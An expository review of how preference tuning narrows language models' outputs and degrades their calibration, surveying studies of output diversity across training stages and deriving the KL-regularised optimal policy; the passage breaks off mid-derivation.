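# Mode collapse, calibration loss and what a preference-tuned language model's outputs reveal about its predictions

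## What does it mean to read a model's beliefs from its outputs?

A large language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a huge body of existing text. After that stage, its probabilities often work as forecasts: among the factual questions where it gives its answer a 70% probability, the answer is right roughly 70% of the time. To make the assistants that most people use, developers train the model further by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This makes the model much easier to work with, but it also concentrates its output on a few typical answers, which researchers call mode collapse, and often means that its probabilities no longer match how often its answers are right.

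Predictions about the world may still underlie that narrowed output, and an outsider may be able to recover them from what the model writes. Both depend on what the output probabilities represent. Depending on how the model was trained, a probability over words can be a forecast of text, a judgment about the world, or just the rule a program uses to pick its next move.

### From predicting text to choosing replies

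Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 0.70 to "Canberra", 0.20 to "Sydney" and 0.10 to "Melbourne". (These figures and those in the other small examples below are made up.) To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so two tokens at 0.70 and 0.90 give 0.63. This is called next-token prediction, and a model trained only to do this is called a base model.

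For each token, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a phrase is followed by "yes" in 70% of its occurrences in the training text and by "no" in the rest. A model that puts 0.70 on "yes" has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. The average would be 1.00 bits at a probability of 0.50, 1.10 at 0.90 and 2.00 at 0.99. The penalty is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls this task distribution estimation, and an ideal learner would exactly reproduce the distribution that produced the text.

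Researchers measure how spread out such a distribution is by its entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an outcome that is certain has 0, and the three Australian cities above have 1.16 bits. Users can change the spread without retraining the model by adjusting a setting called temperature, which divides the log-probabilities before the program converts them back into probabilities that sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 changes the cities' probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.51 bits. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the entropy rises to 1.47 bits. The ranking of the cities stays the same, and as the temperature approaches zero the program always writes the top one.

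Everything after the base stage is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good replies and continue next-token training on them, using the same penalty as before. On the open web, a question might be followed by another question 40% of the time, as on a quiz sheet, and by an answer only 30% of the time. In the fine-tuning set, an answer always follows, so training raises the probability the model gives to an answer. Developers normally count only the reply's tokens in the penalty. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks recalls a case where an interpretability tool revealed a training mistake by showing that the model had strangely strong expectations about how the human would behave before the human had written anything.

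Up to this point the model is still copying a distribution, though a cleaned-up one, but preference tuning changes the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices as a score, and training then pushes the language model towards replies that score well. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on the compared pairs directly, without a separate reward model.) Suppose two replies to the same request score 0.9 and 0.8. A model that writes each of them half the time averages 0.85, while one that always writes the better reply averages 0.9, so variety itself adds nothing to the average score.

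Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one reply scores highest, a model trained on reward alone does best by putting all of its probability on that reply. They attribute this to reinforcement learning treating a language model as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy should pick the best action, whereas a generative model should capture a varied distribution. For example, a commuter who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20% is following a policy, and on a day with a 30% chance of rain, the probability of an umbrella is 100%. In practice, developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's score as it moves away from the model that training started from, so real tuned models keep some probability on other replies.

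### Calibration, and a number for the lack of it

A forecaster is calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. For a model that answers questions, the usual definition uses only the probability the model gives its top-ranked answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires that, among all questions where this probability has a given value, the share of correct answers equals that value.

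No finite test can check every value separately, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.90 and it gets 48 right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.60 and it gets 26 right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

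The calibration error depends on how the answers are binned. If all 100 go into one bin, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74. The error is then only 0.04, because overconfidence on the first group and underconfidence on the second partly cancel out. Nakkiran and colleagues use a variant called SmoothECE, which avoids hard bin edges. A low error is also weak evidence of knowledge. If half of the true answers in a test are "Yes", a model that puts 0.50 on "Yes" for every question has a calibration error of zero, but its predictions are useless.

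### When the probability of "Yes" is a forecast

Nobody trains a base model to be calibrated about facts. Nakkiran and colleagues favour the explanation that it becomes calibrated anyway because miscalibration would leave room for a simple improvement, which long training should already have found. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, giving its top answer slightly less probability whenever its confidence is 70% would lower the training loss. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. It is an assumption that base models reach this point, though a fairly weak one, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible in any wider sense.

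The adjustment is simple only if the model can compute its own confidence before it starts answering. This is trivial when the answer is "Yes" or "No", or a letter from A to D, because the whole answer is one token and that token's probability is the confidence. It is harder for longer answers, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris.

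All of this concerns a match between the model's answers and an answer key. What the base model learned, though, was how text continues, and the two agree only as far as writers are right. For a yes-or-no question the relation is simple arithmetic:

P("Yes" comes next) = P(true) × P(writers put "Yes" if true) + P(false) × P(writers put "Yes" if false)

If writers always get the answer right, the probability of the word equals the probability of the fact, and a model that puts 0.80 on "Yes" is giving an 80% forecast. But suppose a popular myth has a 2% chance of being true on the evidence, and 60% of pages repeat it even if it is false. If writers always put "Yes" when the claim is true, a perfect predictor of text puts 0.61 on "Yes". That accurately predicts what people write, but it is far above the 2% chance that the claim is true.

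Besides making errors, people choose what to mention, and this also affects a model's outputs. Wagner and Abend cite work showing that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom bother to note that a banana is yellow. They also cite a finding that models favour "heads" even when the prompt calls the coin fair. Opening the prompt with a few questions and their correct answers can help, because the likeliest source of such a text is someone who knows the answers. But question-and-answer text has its own bias, because people who have to name an outcome usually name the likeliest one. If every tipster in the training data picks the favourite, a base model that imitates tipsters perfectly will put all its probability on the favourite, even in races where the favourite has a 55% chance. The calibration of base models on trivia questions, where web pages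 and answer keys mostly agree, therefore doesn't justify reading every probability they produce as a forecast.

A language model's "belief" can mean either its prediction of what text comes next or the probability it assigns to something being true. Wagner and Abend's main example, a biased coin, also covers the action that a tuned model takes. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model of text might put 0.75 on "heads", because its prediction reflects writers' habits as well as the coin's bias. A model that has to guess the next toss, and is rewarded for being right, should put 1.00 on "heads". Neither probability is 0.60, so Wagner and Abend argue that the user should ask for the coin's probability and let the model write the number.

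### "Probably", every time

An early discussion of how tuning changes this appears in the comments under *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus about how repetitive the answers of OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 had become. One commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF (others in the thread say only "Paul"), wrote that such a model should give the best response it can to a request, rather than a random draw from the answers that might be true. If a user asks whether X is true and the model's probability is 80%, the intended behaviour is to answer "Probably" in every sample. Answering "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in 20% would be a fault.

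The arithmetic supports the comment. If claims of this kind are true 80% of the time, a model that answers "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Always answering "Yes" is right in 80%. Always answering "Probably" also tells the user about the uncertainty in a single reply. That last policy has zero entropy because the wording expresses the doubt, rather than the spread of the samples. Narrow output can therefore be correct behaviour, and low entropy alone is not evidence that a model has lost its estimate of the probabilities.

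Preference tuning does change what the output probabilities describe. A probability of 1.00 on "Probably" is the probability that the model will write that word. janus asked whether it still made sense to think of text-davinci-002's outputs as "probabilities". They are probabilities in the arithmetic sense, since they sum to one and govern which token the program draws, but there is no longer a reason to expect them to match a frequency outside the model. They describe an action, which depends on both what training rewarded and how likely things are. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that RLHF models put nearly all of their next-token probability on a single token, as we would expect of a policy that has settled on its best move.

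However, the commenter expected that the model in question was not competent enough to answer "Probably" every time and would answer "Yes" every time instead. The outputs of both policies have the same entropy, but a constant "Yes" does not convey the 80%. With a base model, one could still use the token probabilities, but according to the comment, this is not possible with a tuned model. The post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* acknowledges that GPT-4's calibration got worse under RLHF, which offers some support for this claim.

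Some tasks also require varied outputs. A user may want to pick a favourite from ten drafts, or take a majority vote over several attempts at a problem, and ten identical attempts are no more useful than one. Korbak and colleagues go further than the comment and call the reward objective itself flawed, arguing that people would not want a model that writes only the single best reply, even if a perfect measure of human preferences identified one. They allow that someone who needs a translation or a summary may care only about the best version, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it lets people measure the model's uncertainty before they rely on it where the stakes are high. The argument about uncertainty seems the stronger objection. The "Probably" policy answers it only when the model puts its doubt into words, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot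 directly measure whether the spread across replies is sensible.

### Four ways to read the output

The direct way to recover the 80% from the model's behaviour alone is to look up the token probabilities. If "Yes" has 0.60 and "No" has 0.15, with the rest on other wordings, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.80 for "Yes". This assumes that the other wordings would have split between yes and no in the same proportion.

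Many providers don't show token probabilities, but repeated samples can be used instead. This involves asking the same question many times at temperature 1, grouping the replies that mean the same thing, and counting each group. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model for the grouping, so if seven out of ten replies name Paris, in whatever words, the confidence in Paris is 70%. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true confidence is 70%, the standard error is 14 percentage points with ten samples and under five with a hundred. Because samples are drawn from the token probabilities, they also reflect any changes tuning has made to those probabilities.

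A verbal report avoids the spread. The user asks for a probability, and the model answers "80%" or "likely". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction. They hold that it is the theoretically sound method unless someone trains a separate probability estimator, because the best single reply to a request for a probability is the probability. Their argument is that the model is giving the right kind of reply, but the probability it states can still be wrong. The report is also an action, so reward can shape it as it can any other text the model writes.

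Choices are the least direct evidence of a model's beliefs. Suppose a model that maximises expected points can exchange 3 points for a ticket worth 10 points if X is true and nothing otherwise. It will accept whenever it gives X a probability above 30%, so even a firm acceptance shows only that its probability is above 30%. If the same model refuses to exchange 9 points for the ticket, its probability lies between 30% and 90%, and further offers narrow the range. Each offer is a threshold question, a choice whose better answer changes when the probability passes a set value. Even if a model is completely certain in every reply, a reader could still infer its probability from the series.

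We can read a model's beliefs from its token probabilities or from repeated samples only if its distribution over words still reflects its uncertainty. The first method also requires access to the probabilities, while the second only requires drawing enough samples. Verbal reports reveal beliefs only if the model can state its uncertainty accurately, and choices do so only if all the model's decisions fit a single set of probabilities and a known set of payoffs.

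## How much do outputs narrow, and at which stage of training?

Asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers reveals its uncertainty only if the answers still vary. Until about 2023, most of what people knew about this variation came from anecdotes, and the best-known one attributed the narrowing to the wrong training method.

### The model that favoured 97

*Mysteries of mode collapse* compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, an OpenAI base model. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and that number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% under an even spread. When the prompt attributed the number to a fair die, text-davinci-002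 favoured the highest face. But when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, it gave a flatter distribution than davinci did, so the narrowing depended on the format of the request.

janus also tried to restore variety by raising the temperature. For the question "Are bugs real?", a temperature of 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text broke down into nonsense, and until it did, the model stayed close to its stock reply that there is no one answer. When janus rewrote part of an answer by hand, the model usually worked its way back to much the same ending.

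The post originally attributed text-davinci-002's narrow outputs to RLHF. janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model and added a correction at the top. OpenAI describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written replies and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating of 7. Those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, so some of text-davinci-002's narrowness may have come from a model that was trained with RLHF.

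A follow-up post tried text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Over four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two models. The post described its conclusions as uncertain, but reported no known strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. One commenter objected that the post measured the entropy of only the next token. A model can have many options at every word and still end every story with a wedding party, as one RLHF model reportedly did. Both posts relied on a handful of prompts and on models whose training data outsiders could not inspect. They suggest that a model can collapse without any reinforcement learning of its own, but they can't show how much each stage contributes.

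### Same prompt, different prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and ran RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries per post from each model for 500 posts, at temperature 1.

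They scored the diversity of a set of outputs (D) in three ways: by counting distinct word sequences, by measuring how far apart the outputs are in meaning, and by checking how often they contradict each other. They applied each score in two settings:

per-input diversity = average over prompts of D(the 16 outputs for one prompt)

across-input diversity = D(one output from each prompt)

RLHF produced much less diverse outputs for the same input than supervised fine-tuning, in both wording and meaning. Across different inputs, RLHF outputs were only slightly less diverse. On scales from 0 to 1, both models' across-input scores were roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for wording and 0.7 to 0.8 for meaning. The contradiction score did not differ meaningfully between the models, either for the same input or across inputs.

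The reward model alone doesn't explain the loss of across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries at a time from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across-input diversity in wording and meaning stayed as high as before or rose. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β reduced per-input diversity further, even though it should hold the policy closer to the fine-tuned model.

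The experiment compares RLHF with supervised fine-tuning but not with the base model, so it can't show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. In early tests on general instructions, the same diversity scores showed no meaningful difference between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because the scores suit short texts and the replies to instructions were long.

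For someone trying to read a model's beliefs, the two kinds of diversity matter in different ways. Estimating a probability from repeated samples requires per-input diversity, whereas inferring beliefs from choices requires only that the answers change from one question to the next as the underlying probabilities change. Information theory has a measure of how much an answer reveals about the question behind it:

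information = entropy of answers over all questions − average entropy of answers to a single question

Suppose a model gives umbrella advice for 100 days, and rain is likely on half of them. If it recommends an umbrella only on those days, the entropy of its advice is 1 bit over all days and 0 for any single day, so each answer carries 1 bit of information about the weather. If it flips a coin each day, both entropies are 1 bit and the answers carry no information about the weather. The same is true if it always recommends an umbrella, although both entropies are then 0. Per-input collapse, where the model repeats one answer to the same input, therefore makes repeated sampling uninformative, but the model's choices can still be informative if they vary between inputs. Complete across-input collapse, where it gives every input the same answer, makes both uninformative.

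On this view, the small loss of diversity across inputs is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to infer a model's beliefs from its outputs. Summaries of different posts differ because the posts do, so high diversity across inputs shows that the output still depends on the prompt. But the output could vary with the topic without reflecting the model's probabilities.

### When the best move is a random one

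Narrow output can be correct, as with the model that answers "Probably" every time, but not when the task calls for a random draw. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested such tasks on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They compared the base model with Meta's post-trained version and with three models from Tulu, an open recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

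They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, and 7 was already the most common. The post-trained models deviated from an even spread by roughly ten times as much or more, and Meta's version answered 7 most of the time. Among the post-trained models, the one with only supervised fine-tuning deviated least. Every 70-billion-parameter model gave less even answers than its smaller counterpart.

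Asking for ten numbers in one reply made the overall counts more even. The three large Tulu models came closer to a uniform spread than the large base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers have about a 0.15% chance of containing no repeats, yet this was the most common outcome for all the post-trained models. The base models most often produced three repeats, which is also the most common number in truly random draws.

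West and Potts then had the models play two games against a program that had access to their next-token probabilities and always chose the best counter-move. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time loses 50% of rounds and wins 25%, because the program always plays paper. Its net score is −25. In hide-and-seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places and the program searches the one the model is most likely to pick. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

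| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with DPO added | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

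The base model did best in every column but still fell well short of random play. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

The evidence on creative writing is more limited. West and Potts ran poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three large models, and collected 720 human comparisons. The base model wrote the poem that people judged most original in all four contests, but it never wrote the one they judged most pleasant, and it wrote their favourite only once. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If raters elsewhere have similar tastes, training on their preferences would favour pleasant poems over unusual ones.

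### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the most detailed account by stage. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every stage of post-training. The 13 checkpoints they tested have 7 billion parameters each and belong to three lines with a common base:

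- **Think** (three checkpoints) writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) answers directly. Its supervised data consist of about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

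The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested opinions. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and compared the final answers without the reasoning. Their main measure is the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt, so it covers only per-input diversity. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

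| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

They also computed a Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers. It ranges from 1, if all 16 answers are alike, to 16, if they are all unrelated. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 at the end of the Think and Instruct lines.

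The Instruct row doesn't show that Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. Further supervised training on different data raised that to 62%, before DPO cut it to 39%. So supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the new data's broader range of sources. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in content and format, and nobody varied only the number of teachers.

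The effect of DPO also depends on earlier training. It reduced diversity by 23 points in Instruct and only 4 in Think, probably because Think had little diversity left. Some large effects of reinforcement learning don't show up in the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

RL-Zero's 93% is limited evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is harmless to diversity, because most of these models had not changed much in ability either. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A variant trained for longer on code is more informative because its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers overall stayed slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs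 were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

Think lost much of the base model's diversity where people might most want variety. The loss was 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. For stories, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 to 2.6, though an AI judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. Measured only by wording, the stories would seem more diverse after post-training, because the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 even as the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

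Semantic distance can also be misleading as a measure of a model's beliefs. "The claim is true" and "The claim is false" can be very close in semantic distance because they share a topic and most of their words. The contradiction score is 0 when answers imply each other, 1 when they are neutral and higher when they conflict. It barely changed on TruthfulQA, at 0.97 for the base model, 0.99 for Think and 0.90 for Instruct. Kirk and colleagues' contradiction score did not change either. Some disagreement between samples may therefore survive a large drop in semantic diversity, but this evidence is weak because unrelated sentences also score close to 1.

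### Turning off the reasoning

Think's outputs could be narrow because of its format. A model that reasons before it answers might reach the same conclusion each time, even if its direct answers would vary. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the Think models had to answer at once.

Removing the reasoning did not restore diversity on questions with a definite answer. On GSM8K, diversity was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, compared with 0.172 for the base model, and accuracy fell from 93% to 75% when the reasoning was removed. On TruthfulQA, diversity rose only from 0.075 to 0.089, compared with 0.353 for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that removing the reasoning never restores diversity.

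The paper's own figures for summaries contradict the word "never". When a reasoning model was switched to direct answers, the diversity of its summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for one set of news articles, against 0.279 for the base model, and from 0.092 to 0.167 for another, against 0.451. The summaries also got much worse. On Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred 13% of them to the reference summary, down from 38%, so some of the regained variety may be variety in errors. The conclusion that switching to direct answers doesn't bring back the base model's spread still holds for mathematics and factual questions, which are closest to the problem of reading a model's beliefs.

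### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

Some of the loss in diversity is desirable because the model stops giving wrong answers. For example, a base model asked 16 times for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" ten times and "Sydney" six times, while a tuned model answers "Canberra" every time. To separate this effect from a narrowing among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable results.

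How much of the diversity loss comes from removing wrong answers depends heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers alone. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and under 10% on HumanEval. Even where most of the loss came from removing errors, the remaining answers were very similar. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers amounted to 1.7 effectively different ones, and the final Think model's to about 1.3.

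When tuning removes wrong answers from a model's outputs, it also removes evidence about what the model believes. The base model answers "Sydney" 6 times out of 16, which shows that it is unsure. If the tuned model still gets some questions of this kind wrong, 16 identical answers don't show that uncertainty.

Majority voting shows how much information the samples contain. On GSM8K, taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model for mathematics both got about 49% right. Voting added 7 percentage points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as diverse. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy for every model, because the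 most frequent answer was often a misconception.

### Too much variety

A base model's spread includes its errors, so measuring how much variety a tuned model has lost relative to its base model doesn't show how much it should have. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used people as the standard instead. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options, their collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that puts 80%, 15% and 5% on the same options has a collision probability of about 0.67, which is 1.75 times as high. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

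The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for its answer. Three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B started closest to 1. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of programs rather than exact matches, the median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, and both Qwen models were more varied. Because Qwen3.5-4B was too narrow on the surveys but too diverse on code, over-dispersion, like collapse, depends on the task as well as the model.

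Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. On code, ratios above and below 1 also moved towards 1. Very small datasets could move the ratio further from 1, however. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before falling back towards 1.

They also prove a limit on how far the diversity can be off:

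|collision probability of model − collision probability of people| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the average extra training penalty, in natural-log units, from predicting people's answers with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If KL is 0.01, the model's and people's collision probabilities (the chance that two answers match) differ by at most 0.1. Before the model gets that close, its collision probability can be too high or too low. Random variation between training runs makes matching answers more likely on average, while errors that take probability away from the most common answers make them less likely.

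A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong probabilities. If people choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that gives those options 20%, 30% and 50% has the same collision probability, 0.38. Even if the model's probabilities matched people's exactly, they would describe how people's answers vary, which may have little to do with how uncertain the model should be about a fact.

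### Supervised data or preference tuning?

The strongest evidence that preference tuning narrows outputs comes from comparing models before and after it. Kirk and colleagues found that applying RLHF after supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the diversity of outputs for each input, and Olmo's Instruct line lost 23 points after DPO. West and Potts's games also let us estimate the effect of each stage in the Tulu models, because each model builds on the one before. At 70 billion parameters, DPO lowered the net score by 36 points in hide-and-seek and by 13 in rock-paper-scissors, while the final reinforcement learning stage changed each score by less than 4.

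The same model had already lost 45 points in hide-and-seek and 6 in rock-paper-scissors during supervised fine-tuning, which also accounts for nearly all of Think's loss. Which stage causes the larger loss therefore depends on the task and the data, and also on what a study measures. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study of models from a controlled training setup, reports that the supervised and reward-based steps affect the diversity of token predictions and the diversity of finished outputs differently. This may partly explain why the early posts on OpenAI's models disagreed.

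Much of the narrowing that appears to come from supervised fine-tuning may originate in the preference tuning or reinforcement learning of the models that generated the data. Think learned from two models that had already been through post-training, and Instruct's sources include GPT-4, an RLHF model. A student that copies a narrow teacher perfectly will be just as narrow. In Skobelev and colleagues' surveys, fine-tuning on enough data from people brought the variety of answers close to the human level. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning mostly reproduces the variety in its data, whereas preference tuning can remove variety that the supervised model still had. The data do not seem to determine how diverse the final model is, though, since Think and Instruct lost their diversity at different stages and finished within four points of each other.

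## Why does preference tuning concentrate probability, and is the change reversible?

Preference tuning can narrow a model's outputs even when training goes as planned, because the distribution that best satisfies the usual objective is often narrow. The same mathematics gives a formula for reversing the change, but outsiders seldom have the numbers it requires, and it becomes useless in practice as the KL penalty gets weaker.

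### The best policy for the usual objective

For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a reply y, p(y) the probability that the tuned model gives it, and R(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

J(p) = average of R(y) under p − β × KL(p‖p₀)

Here KL(p‖p₀) is the average of ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) over the replies y that the tuned model writes. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every reply the same probability.

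To find the best p, define a new distribution:

g(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p‖g)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals g. The best policy is therefore g, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward ÷ β) and renormalises. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

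Z cancels when we compare two replies, a and b:

log odds of a over b after tuning = log odds before tuning + (R(a) − R(b)) ÷ β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its analysis on this equation. Suppose the starting model gives three acceptable answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the odds of A over B are 2 to 1. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, the odds after tuning are 2.2 to 1 at β = 1, 5.4 to 1 at β = 0.1, and about 44,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same difference in reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³.

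*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer a nonzero probability, no answer's probability falls to exactly zero while β is positive. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion is too strong in practice, since nobody will ever sample an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

### From a slim majority to near certainty

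Reward gaps often come from disagreements between people. Developers usually fit the reward model so that the gap between two replies' scores equals the log odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If 51% of raters prefer the first, the gap is log(51 ÷ 49), or about 0.04. If the starting model gives both replies the same probability, the tuned model writes the majority's choice 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

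*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with two possible replies, even β = 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model gives both equal probability. The tuned odds at β = 1 are the starting odds times the raters' odds. If the starting odds are 99 to 1 for one reply and 70% of raters prefer the other, the tuned model still writes the unpopular reply about 98% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model gives one reply essentially no probability and the raters' views make no difference.

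Xiao and colleagues tested how often such lopsided starting odds occur by sampling pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward model were much more spread out. They suspect that reply length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability shrinks with every token added. This makes the result less alarming than it sounds, since a long reply can have a tiny probability even if the opinion it expresses is common and can be worded in many other ways.

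### A preference for typical text

In the three-answer example, nothing yet explains why A should have a higher reward than B if both are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, an idea with long-standing support in psychology. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

R(y) = true quality of y + α × log p₀(y)

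with a further term that is the same for every reply to a prompt. Substituting this into the best policy gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

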